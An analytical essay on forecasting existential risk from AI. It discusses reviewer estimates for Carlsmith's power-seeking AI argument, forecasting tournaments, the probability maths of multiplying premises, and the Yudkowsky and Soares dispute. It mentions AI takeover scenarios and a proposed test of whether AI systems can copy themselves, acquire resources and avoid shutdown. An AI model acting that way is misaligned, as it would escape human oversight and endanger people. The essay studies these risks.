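Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons, which a reader could not tell from the totals alone. Wallace thought that the systems probably wouldn't arrive by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they did. The anonymous reviewer expected them to arrive, but expected early warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage.

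The difference matters more now that events have largely settled the first premise. If we raise that premise to 100% and leave the others unchanged, Wallace's product rises from about 2% to about 17%, but the anonymous reviewer's rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Neither reviewer has endorsed these figures, and both might change their other answers too. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the first premise only 25% and objected that Carlsmith expected advanced AI too soon. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that human-level AI by 2027 was quite plausible.

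Some of the spread in estimates comes from reviewers answering different questions. The reviewer whose estimate was below 0.001% may have misread the sixth premise. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Nate Soares, whose estimate was above 77%, combined several premises and objected to the way the argument multiplies them. But the gap between Thorstad's 0.1% and Kokotajlo's 75% on premise 3 is hard to explain by wording. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, and didn't think the report had given one.

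The written objections are easier to use than the probability estimates, because an author can act on them without deciding whose estimate is right. Eli Lifland pointed out that the third premise leaves out the possibility that developers might deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He put the risk from all kinds of AI catastrophe at 35–40%, compared with 30% for Carlsmith's argument alone. Neel Nanda thought that the report assumed too much that people decide whether to deploy AI by rationally weighing pros and cons, and that it gave too little attention to bias. Ben Levinstein wanted more on the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily.

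### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

The reviewers wrote separately and had no reason to persuade one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people with opposing views four months and a financial incentive to do so. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, by the institute's count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people selected for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Few of the experts specialized in AI.

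*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again. The organisers paid participants for persuading others and for predicting what others would say, because participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid for accuracy.

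| Median forecast by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

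Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central ones. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes him at length. Another participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was thinking.

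*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, offers a less flattering explanation. Careful Bayesians who shared evidence for four months should have moved closer together. The participants' failure to do so is less puzzling if people mostly look for confirmation when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, the article reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The same pattern would also appear if the worried participants had a theory in which the danger comes late.

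### The adversarial collaboration

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and one topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom they expected to say more than 10%.

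The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Participants debated on an online forum and paired off every two weeks for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

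| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so it would be wrong to say they moved toward the other side. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

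Three of those six credited the much stronger response to AI from governments and the public since GPT-4's release that March. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Another participant cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. The sixth gave no reason. At most a couple of these changes look like responses to the sceptics' arguments.

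The point about takeover matters because the definition was narrower than Carlsmith's. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Like RAND's study of extinction, it left out a future in which AI takes permanent control but billions of people live on in reasonable comfort. But the definition doesn't explain most of the gap, because the medians were 32% and 1% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

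Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries largely matched what the other side had written. There was at least one exception, which a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. The sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, which mirrors their own leading argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

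Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone gave quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

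This is partly because a coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Sceptics with such low estimates must therefore expect the answer to almost any question to leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

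The two groups' long-run forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

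The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard and that society would respond to danger. The concerned group reasoned from what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

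Readers of the institute's summary drew opposite lessons from this. One argued that if a complicated argument fails to move intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, so the concerned group may argue at length because their position requires it, not because they like long arguments. Both points seem fair, but neither shows whether the break will happen.

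### How the forecasters have done since

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

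*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated AI progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the results do not show that the sceptics have lost the argument. The two groups' errors did not come only from underestimating the pace of change, because both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk.

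The AI results also concern a point on which the groups mostly agreed. Nearly all the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Faster progress counts against the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, and against a date like 2450. It is much weaker evidence on whether advanced systems will be hostile or whether people could stop them.

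### Whether criticism can help without changing minds

These results do not show that criticism is of little use on this subject. That conclusion assumes that criticism helps only by persuading people and that persuasion makes them more accurate, and the evidence is against both assumptions.

In the job-candidate experiment, 12 groups chose the right candidate although every member had begun by supporting a wrong one. The dissenters in those groups didn't win support for their original choices, but their disagreement seems to have helped by making everyone consider the candidates for longer. In Team B's case, the official estimate moved in the critics' direction, perhaps because they pushed it, and the forecasts they were pressing for turned out to be too high.

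Agreement can also make people less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the right probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%. If the two groups in the adversarial collaboration had both settled on 10%, the concerned group's error would have fallen from 19 percentage points to 9, but the sceptics' would have risen from less than 1 point to 9. The groups instead ended the project at 20% and 0.12%, which can't both be about right given the same evidence, so at least one group was still far from the right answer.

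Refusing to change one's mind can also be reasonable. Someone who has already heard an argument and taken it into account has no reason to update when an opponent repeats it, and the concerned participants probably knew most of the sceptics' arguments before they started. This is less true of the superforecasters in the first tournament, some of whom had never looked closely at the subject, and it is harder to excuse them on these grounds after a median of 80 hours' work.

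The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, and they may be the hardest to persuade. An undecided reader might get more from the exchange than the participants did. After reading about the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate of AI extinction risk from 33% to 20–25%, mostly because so many capable people disagreed with him. He thought the sceptical arguments McCluskey reported were poor.

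Neither project can show whether criticism improved or worsened anyone's judgment, because neither had a comparison group that considered the same questions for the same time without opponents. The first tournament allows a partial test, since participants recorded forecasts before and after hearing criticism, and researchers can compare the two sets on questions that have since resolved. News during those months could also have changed the forecasts, so a fair test would need a second group that saw the news but not the criticism.

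Even a good result would come from questions that resolve within a few years. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that existential risk gives forecasters only slow feedback on their accuracy and few good substitutes for it. For now, the most useful criticism is probably the kind that Lifland and Levinstein supplied, which identifies a specific gap that the author can fill and others can check.

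## The arithmetic of splitting an argument into premises

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers followed his method of giving each premise a probability and multiplying. Critics say this makes a claim look less likely than it is, and call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Much of that dispute is about how people choose their numbers, which arithmetic can't settle. But for any given numbers, arithmetic determines what the product means and when it differs from the probability of the conclusion.

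### The chain rule

The rule for two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), holds because P(B given A) is defined as P(A and B) / P(A). We can then treat "A and B" as a single claim, add C in the same way, and continue for any number of premises:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁ to Aₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule. It holds whether or not the premises influence one another, because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The premises can also be taken in any order. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that the train is late if it rains, which makes a 20% chance of both. If we start with the train instead, there might be a 25% chance that it is late and an 80% chance of rain if it is late, and 25% × 80% is also 20%.

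Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's six figures, each conditional on the earlier premises being true, must accept 5.1% as the probability that all six premises are true. A critic can dispute one of the figures, or argue that the probability of all six premises being true isn't the probability of a catastrophe.

### Other routes to the conclusion

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it has a false premise. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Plantinga illustrates this with a party. There is a 90% chance that Paul will be there, and a 90% chance that Eleonore will be there if he is. The chance that both come is 81%, but Plantinga says only that Eleonore's chance is at least 81%, because she might come without Paul. If there is a 50% chance that she comes when he doesn't, her total chance is 81% + (10% × 50%), or 86%.

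The same sum works for any argument whose premises, taken together, guarantee its conclusion:

P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion if some premise is false)

If the product is 5%, and the conclusion has a 5% chance of being true in the other 95% of cases, the total is 5% + 4.75%, or about 10%. This correction is larger when the product is smaller. The same 5% chance would raise a product of 50% only to 52.5%, but it would raise a product of 0.1% to about 5.1%, roughly a fiftyfold increase.

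Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for other routes, which implies a 1–2% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI if at least one of his premises fails. Lifland gives 30% for the argument and 35–40% for all kinds of AI catastrophe, which implies a 7–14% chance of some AI catastrophe if at least one premise fails. Part of the difference is that Lifland was counting more kinds of catastrophe. A reader who compared only their estimates for the six premises would miss this difference.

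Some premises, if false, leave more room than others for catastrophe to happen another way. If premise 2 is false and the incentives to build powerful planning systems are weak, a government might build them anyway. But if premise 5 is false and humanity keeps its power, that rules out most of the catastrophes Carlsmith had in mind. Unnecessary detail also makes the product misleading. Suppose someone adds a premise that the AI systems will gain power mainly by hacking, and gives it a 50% chance. The product halves, but the danger hasn't changed, because the systems could gain power in some other way.

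### Steps with a common cause

A single underlying fact can make several premises true or false together. For example, someone might think two views of AI are equally likely. On the pessimistic view, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and on the optimistic view, each has 30%. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%.

That answer is much too low. If the gloomy view is right, the chance that all six steps hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the hopeful view is right, it is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. The average of the two is 26.6%, nearly six times the first answer.

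The chain rule gives the right answer if the person estimates each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The first step is three times as likely on the gloomy view as on the hopeful one, so assuming it has happened should raise the probability of the gloomy view from 50% to 75%. The second step then has a probability of (75% × 90%) + (25% × 30%), which is 75% rather than 60%. Assuming that each further step has happened makes the gloomy view more likely still.

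| Step | Probability of the gloomy view, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 26.6% |

People can believe they have conditioned on the earlier premises when they haven't. Someone might suppose that the first five steps have happened and still give the sixth a 60% chance, because that is how likely such things generally seem. But if all five had happened, that would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view, and the estimate for the sixth should reflect it. We can't tell from Carlsmith's figures whether he made this adjustment, because his premises concern different matters and there is no reason to expect their probabilities to rise steadily.

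Dependence can also make the true figure lower than the product of the averages. Suppose a serious AI accident and a later loss of control each have a 60% chance overall, but an accident would lead to regulation that reduces the chance of losing control to 50%. The chance of both is then 30%, but multiplying the two averages gives 36%.

### What a set of premises guarantees

Sometimes we know roughly how likely each premise is but not how the premises depend on one another. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how uncertain the conclusion can be in that case. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), define a claim's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

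A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, and it equals that sum when no two are ever false together. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the rule with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so if both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if one premise is 90% likely and another 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%. It is at most 80%, just as the overlap can't exceed the length of the shorter match.

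Ten premises that are each 95% likely guarantee only a 50% chance that the conclusion is true, because their 5% uncertainties can add up to 50%. Suppose there are twenty equally likely futures. In ten of them exactly one premise fails, a different one each time, and in the other ten they all hold. Each premise is true in nineteen of the twenty futures, but all of them are true in only ten. If the premises were independent, the chance that all ten are true would be about 60%, and if they always failed together, it would be 95%.

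Adams and Levine also show that the worst case is always possible when the conclusion depends on every premise. A conclusion that depends on twenty premises, each 95% likely, could therefore have a probability of zero. A lottery with a million tickets and one winner is an extreme case. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is false.

An argument can avoid this problem if its conclusion doesn't depend on any single premise. In Adams and Levine's example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people records 629 as Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, since one wrong record could make that conclusion false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because up to 29 of the 629 records could be wrong without affecting the conclusion.

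The guarantee also requires a valid argument. In Edgington's example, if Mary has a 90% chance of getting a higher mark than John on a test, and John has an 80% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue, then Mary has at least a 70% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. But the same chances of winning tennis matches would guarantee nothing about a match between Mary and Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

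Adams's rule is of little use with Carlsmith's figures. The doubts about his six premises add up to 215%, so the rule would guarantee nothing. It also requires the probability of each premise on its own, but Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, and Adams and Levine left conditional claims for later work. With conditional probabilities, the chain rule gives the exact probability that all six premises are true. Likewise, if each of the ten 95% figures is conditional on the earlier premises, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%, however the premises depend on one another.

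### When the argument itself is faulty

All of this assumes that whoever made the argument reasoned correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on the supposition that its own argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is:

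P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

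A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model of the particular case, or the calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

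Long calculations are especially vulnerable to error. One safety analysis of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

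That 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, though, and most mistakes wouldn't mean that the Earth was in danger. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions. But if such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the surviving ones would be around to consider the question, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

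The possibility of a faulty argument matters much less for moderate probabilities, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's reasoning is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, his estimate falls from 5.1% to about 4.3%, and if the risk is 20%, his estimate rises to about 8%. The correction can go either way because the true risk could easily be higher or lower than 5%, whereas almost any correction to an estimate of one in a billion would raise it.

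Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is far more exposed to errors in the reasoning behind it. If there is a 1% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total is about 0.01%, or 500 times his figure. Anyone who uses his figure as the overall probability of catastrophe must therefore be extraordinarily confident in the reasoning that produced it. This doesn't show that he misjudged any premise.

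A conclusion is more secure when several independent arguments support it. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for giving three reasons why it wouldn't produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed any danger. If both arguments were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would still show that black holes grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments have to fail before the study's conclusion is in doubt, whereas a single error could undermine a chain of 30 steps.

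### The debate over dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion were arguing about long chains of premises two decades before Carlsmith's report. Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, held that historical evidence alone can't justify firm belief in the central Christian claims, such as that Jesus was God incarnate and that his death atoned for human sin. He thought Christians know these things through faith produced by the Holy Spirit. To show how weak the historical case was, he built a version of it based loosely on the work of Richard Swinburne, another Christian philosopher, and gave every step a probability he considered generous.

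| Step, given background knowledge and the earlier steps | Plantinga's probability |
|---|---|
| God exists. | At least 90% |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humanity. | 90–100% |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims. | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead. | 60–80% |
| By raising Jesus, God endorsed his teachings. | 90% |
| The extension of those teachings to the central Christian claims is true. | 70–90% |

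Multiplying the lowest values gives 21%, and multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives about 35%. Plantinga called it "ludicrous" to assign exact numbers to such things, but thought that vague reasoning should still roughly follow the rules of probability. He concluded that someone with only the historical evidence should be agnostic. Under what he called the principle of dwindling probabilities, people who argue in this way can't show that a step is probable and then add it to what they know, but have to keep multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

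This warning is fair. If each of ten steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. Someone who treats each step as settled before moving to the next will still end up confident that all ten are true.

In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne (2004) accepted the multiplication but not what Plantinga inferred from it. He first pointed out that the probabilities of other routes to the conclusion have to be added. For example, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church that Jesus founded, even if that teaching wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus had said. Plantinga had acknowledged such routes by writing "at least", but did not estimate how much they add.

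Swinburne also argued that if length alone made a conclusion doubtful, we would have to doubt most of history and science. Suppose someone examines a random 90 out of 100 widgets and finds them all red. It seems reasonable to give a 90% chance that all 100 are red. That conclusion combines ten further claims, one for each remaining widget, so each must have a probability of about 99% given the earlier ones. The probabilities stay high because every red widget is evidence about the next, as in the example of the two views of AI.

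His last objection was that Plantinga had included all the evidence at the start. If each new claim comes with new evidence, a longer set of claims can end up more probable than a shorter set was before that evidence was added. In later work, Swinburne gave God's existence a probability of one half on general evidence. He then argued that the historical evidence about Jesus raises the probability of God's existence, the Incarnation and the Resurrection together above one half. This argument depends on his judgment, which many people would reject, that the historical evidence would be very improbable if there were no God.

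Suppose there is a 50% chance that a suspect was in town on the night of a burglary, and a 10% chance that he did it if he was. The chance that he was in town and did it is 5%. The police then find a fingerprint that matches his. The chance of a match was 90% if he is guilty and 0.1% if he isn't. The match raises the chance that he was in town and did it to 98%, which is higher than the earlier 50% chance that he was in town. But it also raises the chance that he was in town to 99%, so the longer claim is still slightly less probable than the shorter one on the same evidence.

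McGrew (2004), in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, argued that Plantinga had misunderstood how the historical case works. In the burglary example, the mistake would be to multiply the old 50% chance that the suspect was in town by the new 99% chance that he did it if he was. The result could never exceed 50%, however good the fingerprint evidence. Similarly, if someone starts with a 50% chance that God exists and never revises it, no amount of evidence for the Resurrection can raise its probability above 50%. But evidence for a miracle is also evidence for a God who could perform it, so the probability that God exists has to change too.

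The two sides disagree about how this ended. Plantinga (2006) replied to McGrew in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*, and McGrew and McGrew (2006) answered him in the same issue of *Philosophia Christi* with *On the historical argument*. The McGrews thought he was still using the old probability of God's existence where he needed the new one. But William Lane Craig (2020) says in *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* that Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and kept his objection only against Swinburne's original version of the argument. Craig defends the historical case himself, so he isn't neutral.

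On fixed evidence, adding a claim to a conjunction can never make it more probable. But the number of steps doesn't show how improbable the conjunction is, because ten steps at 99% each leave it likely, while ten at 80% each leave it unlikely. Swinburne advised critics to attack the details of an argument, and his advice also applies to people who dismiss Carlsmith's argument merely because it has six premises.

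McGrew's point matters whenever new evidence about AI arrives. Suppose power-seeking AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, and everyone agreed that Carlsmith's first four premises had come true. If his probabilities for the last two premises stayed the same, the probability of all six would be 40% × 95%, or 38%. Someone who updated only the fourth premise and kept the old 20.8% for the first three would get about 8%.

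## The dispute over multiplying premises in AI risk arguments

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had got through four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the remaining two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%.

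Eliezer Yudkowsky made this forecast his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He described people who list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and get a small number. He thought three mistakes were usually responsible:

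- *They don't condition far enough.* Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 entering the last two stages, not a candidate who had already got through four. Yudkowsky thought this was hard to avoid even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
- *They avoid extreme probabilities.* The markets' 74% implied something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market to back it up. People who won't give such figures can make anything look improbable by adding stages.
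- *They leave out alternative routes.* The outcome may not need every stage on the list. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Trump's success doesn't refute Silver, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 74% and 25% is better evidence against him, but Silver's 25% was an average over every way Trump might have got through four stages, including narrowly, while the market odds reflected how well he had actually done. Still, for that average to be right, Trump's chances would have had to be far below 25% in many of the other cases, which seems unlikely for a candidate with only two stages left. Yudkowsky also chose the example after seeing how the race was going. A fair test would need a large set of forecasts made by multiplying, including those where the improbable event didn't happen.

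Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) responded to the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and a reply from him now appears below Yudkowsky's text. He wrote that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest, and that he would love cryonics to work.

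A reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and hardly anyone could adjust all of them this way.

None of this shows that multiplying is a mistake, since the chain rule is always true. Another reader complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" confuses splitting a question into stages with making one of the three mistakes in the process. The name also lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. Yudkowsky's three complaints don't justify his advice not to reason in stages at all. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki version of his text, calls the approach "a doomed methodology". But one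 commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters split questions into stages all the time.

### Soares's objection to Carlsmith's 5%

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this criticism of Carlsmith's six-premise argument. He wrote that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

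Carlsmith's three-premise version doesn't fit this explanation very well, because answers near 50% on each premise would have produced a total nearer to 12.5% than to his 4.6%. But he had tried to make his two versions agree, so this is weak evidence that he avoided the problem.

Soares gave his own probabilities for the same three premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
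|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe systems that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Soares and Carlsmith differed most over what unsafe systems would do once deployed. Soares thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he didn't expect a warning on that scale. He also doubted that people would act on one. He predicted that even the coronavirus pandemic, a $10 trillion warning, wouldn't lead governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked strong reactions against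 nuclear power. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, countries would ban research and might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres.

This disagreement is about technology and politics, and would remain even if both men had conditioned their probabilities perfectly. Carlsmith suggested this when he guessed that he gave more weight than Soares to the optimistic possibility at many points, and that the differences added up.

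Soares also tested his own estimates. He quickly gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% from his three-premise version. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to condition enough, and said his real estimate was higher than either. Rounding to the nearest five points could explain the drop just as well, since raising the 90% to 95% and one of the 95% figures to 100% would close the gap.

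Soares's objection to the direction of the argument is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith's appendix also restates the case positively, as the chance that things go well, to see whether people answer differently when being cautious no longer means giving a low number. Soares replied that the structure is unchanged, because humanity still survives if any one premise fails. Giving each of the six premises a probability of 50% therefore yields a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

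Soares wanted to see a version of the argument in which survival requires several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of all three is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but a cautious person might have chosen them.

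### What Carlsmith said in reply

Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three were missing. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival in such cases were 30%, the total chance of survival would be 46%.

The 22.5% is therefore a minimum for survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a minimum for catastrophe. Someone who accepted both sets of figures would know only that the risk lies between 5% and 77.5%. To narrow the range, they would have to estimate the probability of the routes that both calculations leave out.

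Carlsmith also argued that an argument's structure is more than a matter of presentation. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. That claim requires several unlikely things, and anyone who judged it as a whole might miss how improbable it is. Other claims need only a few things to be true. He thought the skill lay in finding the steps that a claim actually needs.

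If one fact affects several steps, Carlsmith suggested making it a premise. Silver could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then Trump's chances with and without that advantage. For AI, Carlsmith suggested considering a sudden jump in capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw no strong connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful systems arrive, so he expected some of the premises to stay fairly independent.

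Carlsmith conceded that he was thinking of raising his figure for premise 5, because if AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over. But he doubted that cases in which one of his premises was false, such as the accidental deployment of a dangerous system, made up more than half the risk. Even if they made up half, his total would only double to about 10%.

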